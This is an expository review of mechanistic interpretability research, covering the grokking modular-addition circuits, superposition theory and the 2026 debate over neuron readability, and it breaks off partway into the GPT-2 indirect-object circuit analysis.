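Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in waves as the inputs changed. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used 5 of these.

Step 2 requires multiplying a function of *a* by a function of *b*. Attention heads are well suited to this because a head multiplies what it reads from a token by the share of attention it gives that token. In two of the four heads, both factors were waves of the same frequency, so their product supplied terms for the trigonometric identities. The other two heads only strengthened the embeddings.

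For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The output weights use ten directions from the MLP, one cosine and one sine for each of five frequencies. Along each direction, cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) or sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) explained 93–98% of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the about 1.4 million logits the network produces across all inputs.

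The ablations were even more convincing. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the test loss by only 3%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any of the five key frequencies from the logits severely hurt performance, while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

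They repeated the analysis with other random seeds, moduli, depths and amounts of training data. Every network trained with weight decay that learned to generalise used some version of this algorithm, with its own set of frequencies. The fit varied, however, with the cosines explaining 84–92% of the variance in the logits of two-layer networks but only 64% in one network trained on 80% of the sums.

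### What happened before the jump

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at each point in training. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the key frequencies, so it falls as the algorithm takes shape. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums *without* those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. These measures divide training into three phases:

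- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network learns the training sums by heart and makes no use of the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly move. The weights shrink, which suggests that weight decay is pushing the network towards the more economical algorithm.
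- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removes the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly drops.

So the network had already learned the algorithm before its test accuracy improved. Grokking also required an intermediate amount of training data. Networks trained on at least 60% of the sums generalised immediately, while those trained on 10% or 20% still hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, grokking didn't occur.

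This has a serious limitation as a warning system, though, because the researchers needed the finished network to find out which frequencies to track. They suggested a variant that checks all 56 frequencies, but someone would still have to know in advance that the network would learn an algorithm based on frequencies. They also could not predict when the jump would come. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of networks with about 12,000 parameters, adds that grokking depends on the random seed and the numerical environment, so conclusions from a single run can mislead.

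### A second algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and showed that very similar networks can use a different one. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight, so the heads could no longer multiply. These networks still learned to add perfectly.

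They did so by averaging the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the midpoint between the two points lies at 231.4°. Doubling that gives 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is again the angle of 2. Pairs with the same sum all have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The regions around these lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm the Pizza. Doubling the angle takes little more than absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLUs.

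The Pizza has a weakness when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, while that of 6 and 3, which also add up to 2, is only 0.22 away. This shows up in the logits:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))
Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

In the networks with fixed attention, the logit of the correct answer depended strongly on *a* − *b*. When the researchers reduced one such network's embedding to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula 75%.

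Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that blended fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the algorithm they learned switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and some networks near the switch may have used both. But only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles clean enough to meet the paper's strict criterion. Some of the others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future work. Even for modular addition, most of the networks in these experiments may have used algorithms that nobody had reverse-engineered.

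A formula can fit a network's logits well even if the network uses a different algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial logits made with the *Pizza* formula. The 84% it explains for one of Nanda and colleagues' two-layer networks is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the Clock. The 95% for their main network is stronger evidence, especially since they also found heads doing the multiplication.

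Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out a gap in both explanations. Earlier researchers had shown what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how the neurons get from one to the other. For networks with fixed attention, Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] · cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

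Each neuron has its own angle φ and acts like one thin rectangle under the curve. Together, the neurons approximate the area, with an error of 3–5% in the main network.

They also found that the name "Pizza" didn't fully describe these networks. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the complete logits, while the Clock formula explained 98%. Most neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps most where the Pizza is weak. The network therefore produces almost the same output as a Clock through a different computation. Nanda and colleagues had described their network as fully reverse-engineered, but nearly two years later researchers were still learning something basic about how MLPs do modular addition.

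### Two explanations of the same network

If different networks learn the same circuits, understanding a small one helps with the rest. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested whether they do, using groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. One example is addition modulo 113, and another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

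Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks represent each element as a matrix, multiply the matrices for *a* and *b*, and choose the *c* that best matches the product. The Clock is then the special case in which the matrices are rotations. Their evidence resembled that for modular addition. In a network trained on the 120 rearrangements, two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variance in the logits. Removing the parts that were important under the theory ruined performance, while removing the rest did not reduce it.

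"A Toy Model of Universality" found the same general algorithm in networks trained on seven mathematical groups, but the particular matrices varied with the random seed. The paper described this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. A researcher who has understood one network would know what sort of algorithm to look for in the next, but would still have to work out which matrices it uses.

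Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices. Instead, the neurons tracked simpler facts, such as whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to position 5. All the rearrangements that do so form a coset, and enough such facts identify a single rearrangement. More than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks followed coset boundaries at least to some degree, and the great majority did so almost perfectly.

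Most of the evidence for the matrix multiplication explanation fits the coset explanation equally well. The same weights are important under both explanations, so ablating them can't distinguish the two. An ablation can show that a component matters even when the researcher has misunderstood what it does.

Stander and colleagues therefore looked for experiments that could distinguish the two explanations. In the coset explanation, a neuron should be inactive when the answer is in its coset and active otherwise, but the ReLU disrupts this pattern by discarding negative values. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth, which the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect.

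Later work has tried to reconcile the rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, sought a single explanation for networks trained on group operations and checked theirs with formal proofs. For modular addition, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits all use the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine its remainder after division by 91.

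The table for 5 + 4 shows roughly how this works. Frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 gets a positive score from both. McCracken and colleagues prove that, if neurons behave like simple waves, the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their trained networks, which had up to four layers, fit this pattern.

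Whether networks are "universal" depends on how abstract the description is. McCracken and colleagues' plan covers many more networks than the Clock does, but it doesn't specify how a particular network carries it out. Predicting the effect of editing a weight would still require those details.

### Turning explanations into proofs

Ablations usually measure average performance. A more demanding test of an explanation is whether it can help prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* with 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP.

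The simplest way to prove how accurate such a network is is to run it on all 16.8 million inputs. Researchers who understand the mechanism can skip most of that work, but they must assume that any part they can't explain reduces accuracy as much as possible. A good explanation gives a short proof and a guaranteed minimum accuracy close to the true accuracy.

Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that treated the parts of the network separately took about four million times fewer operations and guaranteed 95% accuracy. Shorter proofs that used more of the explanation cut the number of operations by up to another factor of 16, but the best of these guaranteed only about 70%.

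Small, noise-like irregularities in the weights weakened the guarantees. They did little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all cause error in the same direction. Yip and colleagues had the same problem with modular addition. The error of their integral was 3–5%, but without trying every input they could prove only that it was below 48–70%. Gross and colleagues warn that such errors compound from one component to the next, which would make it harder to prove things about models with thousands of components.

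### Addition in language models

Language models also seem to use circles for ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes how models such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J represent numbers as a helix. The helix combines circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line for the number's overall size. Activation patching showed that a helix for *a* + *b* modeled the activations at the last token of a sum well.

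This is close to the Clock, with periods that suit decimal numbers. But the helix did not fully explain how the models represent numbers, since it had less causal effect than a purely statistical summary of the same activations when the task was dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 or solving a simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that models use the helix for addition and may rely on additional structure for other tasks.

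Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found a similar division of labour, in which some components estimate the sum's approximate size and others work out properties that repeat, such as whether it is odd or even. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the answer, another determined that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1.

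The idea of numbers on a circle carried over from the toy network and helped researchers know what to look for in larger models, but their explanations of those models were not as complete. Nanda and colleagues had considered this outcome fairly plausible. They suggested that researchers might recover fragments of large models and understand them by analogy with small ones, but thought it unclear whether the methods would ever explain most of what a large model does.

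### What a known answer makes possible

The main advantage of studying modular addition is that researchers can discover their mistakes, because they can run every input and mathematicians have studied groups for two centuries. Stander and colleagues had these advantages and still found the work hard and the result surprising. If a language model's circuit had two plausible explanations, it would be much harder to notice that one was wrong.

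Knowing the mathematics of a task also helps researchers see structure they might otherwise miss. When a network learns to *multiply* modulo a prime, a Fourier transform can show every frequency at once, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the modular-addition analysis to this task using the discrete logarithm, which rewrites each number as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication becomes addition of the exponents, and numbers ordered by exponent can be placed around a circle, as in modular addition. Researchers have no comparable mathematics for what a language model does when it writes an essay.

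The toy network's internal structure was probably also unusually simple. It had one task with an exact solution, and strong weight decay over thousands of epochs removed the memorised answers. A language model has to memorise many facts because no formula would produce them, so much of what it learns can't be simplified in this way.

This result is still impressive evidence for the existence claim. Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm that nobody had programmed into the network, and three of the paper's five authors were independent researchers. The result is much weaker evidence about scaling, since the analysis took a lot of manual work on a single small circuit. It can't support the usefulness claim, because nobody needs to read the weights to find out whether this network adds correctly when a computer can check all 12,769 sums almost instantly.

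## Toy models of superposition: a theory of why neurons are hard to read

A formula with a single frequency described most neurons in the modular-addition network. Neurons in language models seemed much harder to describe, because many were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things.

This blocks the most obvious way to understand a network, which is to work out what each neuron detects and then read the weights between neurons as rules. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a positive weight from it to a neuron in the next layer might be there because of cats, cars or both. If every neuron responded to ten unrelated things, each weight between two neurons would have a hundred possible interpretations. It would also be hard to rule out an eleventh thing that appears only in inputs nobody has tried, and unforeseen behaviour was what Olah most wanted interpretability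 to catch.

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which explains how such neurons could arise. Other researchers had already suggested that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration. A network could do this because, although a space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *m*. When two features have slightly overlapping directions, each looks faintly active whenever the other is present. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur, and most features of text are rare. Few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example.

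### A network that stores and recovers features

Nobody has a list of the true features of text, so Elhage and colleagues made artificial data with features they chose themselves. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the *n* numbers into a smaller number *m* and then recover the originals:

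h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column *i* of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction the network uses for feature *i*. Its length is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. The biases *b* are constants that training adjusts along with W. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

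Importance stands for how much a real network's predictions would improve if it represented the feature.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like this:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, storing an extra feature never makes up for the interference it causes, so the network gives each of the *m* most important features its own dimension and does not store the rest.

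The ReLU removes some of the interference. If only feature *i* is present and its direction points partly away from that of feature *j*, output *j* is negative before the ReLU. The ReLU then sets it to zero, which is the correct value for an absent feature. A slightly negative bias can let the ReLU remove small amounts of positive interference too.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. The network can use that number for one feature and drop the other, or it can store both with W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. The outputs are then ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

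If x = (0.6, 0), then h = 0.6 and the outputs are 0.6 and 0. If x = (0, 0.8), then h = −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8. In both cases the outputs match the input exactly. But when both features are present, as in x = (0.6, 0.8), h is −0.2 and the outputs are 0 and 0.2, so each is off by 0.6.

Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the probability that a feature is present, and let both features have an importance of 1. Storing both features causes errors only when both are present, which happens with probability p². Each output is then off by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6, so the expected loss summed over the two outputs is p²/3. If the network drops one feature instead, the best constant output for that feature is its mean, p/2, and the expected loss is its variance, p/3 − p²/4.

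| How often each feature is present | Loss if the network drops one | Loss if it stores both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Storing both is better whenever *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. At 1%, it is about a hundred times better.

Whether the network should store both features also depends on their relative importance. When each feature is present half the time, the network should store both only if neither is more than one and a half times as important as the other. Otherwise, it should drop the less important one. When each is present 10% of the time, storing both is best unless one is more than 17 times as important as the other.

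Elhage and colleagues compared the same three options across a wide range of sparsities and importances, and trained ten networks at each point to see which option they learned. The trained networks largely matched the theory. At the boundaries between options, the best possible loss changes continuously but the best weights jump, for example from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Physicists call this a first-order phase change, like water freezing. So a small change in how common a feature is could determine whether it gets its own dimension, shares one or is not represented at all.

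### Five features in two dimensions

The results again depended on sparsity when the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

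In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. The cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the five numbers that reach the ReLUs are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309

The ReLUs remove the negative numbers, but the neighbours still look about a third active. The network could remove this activity completely by using a bias of −0.447 and lengthening its directions to 1.2. A feature with a value of 1 would then come back exactly, but one with a value of 0.5 would come back as 0.28. Training produced a compromise, with a smaller bias and slightly longer directions.

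Elhage and colleagues then made one of the five features rarer than the others. The other four directions gradually moved into its space. Once the feature was about two and a half times rarer, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the network stopped storing that feature.

To measure how much room each feature gets, they defined its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

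Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to a length of 1. The denominator measures how many features share the direction, including feature *i* itself. For an opposite pair it is 1 + 1 = 2, so each feature has half a dimension. For the pentagon it is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so each feature has two-fifths of a dimension, and the five add up to the two dimensions available.

In larger networks, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a twisted box called a square antiprism. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons, which repel each other, would settle on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues found this structure almost too elegant and thought there was a good chance that some of it was peculiar to their toy model.

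A month later, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) analysed the same fraction, which they called "capacity", in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They treated a network's dimensions as a budget that training divides among the features. In their toy model, the best allocation gives the most important features a full dimension each, the least important ones nothing, and those in between a fraction. The fractions are set so that a little more capacity for any of these features would lower the loss by the same amount. Features share dimensions more when inputs are sparser. The analysis suggests that sharing is a sensible use of limited space and doesn't depend on the particular shapes Elhage and colleagues found.

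### From shared directions to shared neurons

The network above stores its features in a space with no special directions. Rotating all of its stored vectors together would leave its outputs unchanged, so it has no hidden neurons that could be polysemantic. A transformer's residual stream is similar. Each MLP neuron, however, applies a nonlinear function to its own input, which makes features more likely to line up with individual neurons.

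Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons at each sparsity level, and examined the best one. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron represented exactly one feature. When they were present 20–50% of the time, three neurons still represented one feature each, while the other two shared three features. At 5–8%, the five neurons represented eight features and all were polysemantic. This could explain why some neurons in real networks are easy to label and others are not.

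A weakness of this setup is that the hidden ReLU serves no useful purpose, and the networks tended to learn ways to bypass it. A further experiment gave it a use by training networks to compute the absolute value of every feature. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this normally takes two neurons per feature. When features were sparse, the networks computed more absolute values than they would have had neurons for at that rate, so they were computing in superposition as well as storing features in it. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". But an absolute value depends on only one feature, and most useful computation combines several.

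Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent two features whose directions are at right angles to each other, each halfway between the neurons' axes. The features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both of them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three alternative causes, along with features that aren't directions. So finding neurons that respond to unrelated things doesn't show that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

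### Predictions and remedies

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, but their results suggest things to look for. The toy networks kept features that often occur together at right angles, and gave opposite directions to features that never do. With two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, the features within each group barely overlapped. If language models behave the same way, researchers might find little superposition within a narrow kind of text, even if the model as a whole has a lot.

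The theory also predicts that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that cause large errors. When features have overlapping directions, an attacker can disturb one by changing many others slightly. In the toy networks, superposition more than tripled vulnerability. If superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples in real networks too, making a network more robust should also make it easier to interpret and less accurate. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to push this idea far because there are other good explanations of adversarial examples.

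They considered three kinds of remedy:

- Train networks without superposition, for instance by penalising the number of active neurons. This would probably make the networks worse, since superposition lets them represent more.
- Leave the network alone and search its activations afterwards for a larger set of sparsely active directions. Mathematicians had studied this problem for years as sparse coding or dictionary learning.
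- Change the network enough to make that search easier.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested training against adversarial attacks. This reduced superposition, but removing it entirely required attacks 80% as large as the input, which is impractical. Much of the field chose the second remedy and built sparse autoencoders.

The choice had a drawback even if the theory was right. A decomposition may recover the features but leave their connections hard to interpret, because two features with overlapping directions can appear connected even when the network doesn't use the connection. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these spurious connections interference weights, which they had come to see as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example.

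### Superposition and scaling laws

Some of the better evidence that superposition matters in language models comes from scaling laws, which describe how loss falls predictably as models grow. Liu, Liu and Gore's *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used a version of the toy model with 1,000 features and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay. When superposition was strong, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/*m* for many different distributions of feature frequency. When it was weak, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

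The reason is mostly geometric. Two random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so doubling the number of dimensions halves the interference. Liu and colleagues found that open language models of different sizes fit this pattern. They also found strong overlap among the vectors these models use to score tokens, as expected when a model has about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of perhaps a few thousand dimensions. These results are evidence of superposition in the residual stream. They are weaker evidence that superposition causes scaling laws, because other theories also predict power laws, and they don't show that individual MLP neurons respond to unrelated features.

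### The return to neurons in 2026

Two publications challenged that last idea in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay is partly a retraction, because Cammarata had worked with Olah on the Circuits series and helped find the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition.

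In that circuit, InceptionV1 appeared to spread a car feature across several dog neurons for later neurons to read back out. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons because the architecture trained its deep layers badly. With ordinary architectural improvements, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions split into separate neurons. The theory would suggest instead that small networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

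For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron builds on its original function during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think its functions were unrelated.

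These percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more careful. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Short written descriptions of the neurons were enough to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although that is a fairly easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues also found some "genuinely polysemantic" neurons.

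Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for two unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts *at once* about 1% of the time or less.

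The first outside check directly relevant to Goodfire's sparsity figures gave mixed results. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many of the strongest neuron activations each of 23 open models must keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, so the neuron count grows more slowly than model size. Still, 286,000 neurons would be a lot to read for one token, even if every one had a clear label. The post does not test Cammarata's 90% figure, but inneratom-ai plans to do so next.

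*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the main directions of variation in the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. These directions are at right angles, so the result is evidence that features are spread across neurons, but not evidence of superposition.

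### What the new findings contradict

The 2026 work contradicts the belief, which many researchers took from the toy model, that a typical MLP neuron in a language model is an arbitrary mixture and that nobody can study the network without first training something to untangle it. The work also undermines the original example from vision, although the evidence for this is mainly Cammarata's own reanalysis.

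The evidence also conflicts on which features share a neuron. The toy networks paired features that never occur together, whereas Cammarata finds that neurons mostly combine related things. The artificial task may explain the difference. It rewards the network for recovering every feature separately, and the features have no meanings, so the network can't gain anything by treating two similar ones alike, but a language model often can. The task left out the kind of generalisation that Cammarata thinks explains most apparent polysemanticity.

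The mathematics of the toy model and the evidence for superposition in the residual stream still stand. Linsefors (2026) takes this middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that the stream needs compression much more than MLP neurons do and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. This fits the toy results reasonably well, since the network in which Elhage and colleagues found pentagons resembles the stream more than it resembles an MLP.

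The new findings also don't rule out every kind of sharing among neurons. Cammarata counts positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron with one job on each side appears as two clean poles, even if the jobs are unrelated. The toy network learned this arrangement for two features in one dimension. Shone and Dunlap's 1% describes what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so the same neuron could still add different things on different occasions. They also found that corrupting a single fact usually means altering many neurons, most of which stand for concepts connected with the fact. Researchers may therefore be able to read a fact that is spread across the model, but they can't find it in any one place.

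How clean a neuron looks also depends on how a feature is defined. Elhage and colleagues mostly meant a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. By that definition, Cammarata's general car neuron represents several features, because a bigger network splits it up. Cammarata would call it one broad concept. Both descriptions fit the same observations, and for someone trying to read the network, the choice between them probably matters less than the fact that the things sharing a neuron are related.

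### What a synthetic model can show

Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, so they could be certain that their networks used superposition. They could also vary one condition at a time and see exactly when superposition began. No experiment on a trained language model offers this certainty or control, because nobody knows what the model's features are, how rare they are or how much each one matters.

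The toy model also assumes that features are directions, which is disputed. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector and added it to a language model's activations at different lengths. Depending on the length, it steered the model towards one of four different tasks. If a direction always stood for one feature, a longer vector should only have produced more of the same behaviour. Hewitt optimised the vector to have this effect, so ordinary features may still fit the assumption, but a model can respond to a direction in ways that the toy model doesn't allow.

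Of the four early results, "Toy Models of Superposition" is the least direct evidence that interpretability is tractable. It gives a possible cause of the difficulty but doesn't decode a trained language model. It did turn a vague complaint about messy neurons into a mathematical problem that researchers had known methods for studying, and a funder could reasonably count that as a plan. But the plan depended on neurons in language models being hard to read for the same reason as neurons in the toy networks. If Cammarata is right, the neurons in language models were mostly readable, and years of work on untangling them addressed a problem that is much smaller in language models than in the toy networks.

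## The indirect-object circuit: interventions on a pretrained language model

Researchers trained the toy networks in the last two sections in order to study how they work. In November 2022, Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to explain a behaviour of GPT-2 small. OpenAI had trained this model to predict ordinary text from the web, without simplifying its design or training data to make it easier to interpret. It has a little over 100 million parameters and an MLP in every layer. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

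Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of unreadable neurons by treating whole attention heads as their units.

### The task and the measure

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues chose it partly because a simple rule solves it, which is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that is left. They generated their sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, and either name could come first.

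Their main measure was the logit difference:

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. But the logit difference compares only the two names, and the average probability of the right name was only 49%. A circuit that explains the logit difference explains how the model selects between the two names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

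### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but the change also affects every later head that reads from it. To find out which heads communicate directly, Wang and colleagues developed path patching. It measures the direct effect of one head, the sender, on a receiver, such as the query of a later head or the final residual stream:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store all the activations.
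2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output copied in from the other version. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute.
3. Record what the receiver computes in this run. No other head could react to the change, so any difference came directly from the sender.
4. Run the original sentence once more, set only the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.
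5. Compare the logit difference with the original one, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A large drop means that the path from sender to receiver matters.

The researchers used this method to work backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads' queries, and so on until they reached the names in the sentence.

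### One sentence through the circuit

The circuit they found has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. In the order in which the model computes, it works like this:

1. At "went", two previous-token heads record that the token before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. Four induction heads supply similar information by a different route. They use the record from step 1 to find "went", the token after the first "John".
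3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") attend mostly to the second "John". They pick up the information about the repeated name and pass it on to the queries of the name-mover heads.
4. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to names and copy them to the output. The S-inhibition heads have steered them away from "John", so they attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its logit.
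5. Two negative name-mover heads attend to names in the same way but *lower* their logits. Wang and colleagues suggest that this hedges the model's predictions and avoids a very high loss when it is wrong.

The remaining eight are backup name-mover heads, which normally contribute little.

The researchers tested the name movers by calculating what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence for some other classes of heads was weaker. For the duplicate-token heads, they relied mostly on where the heads attended, and left out checks of the weights for lack of time.

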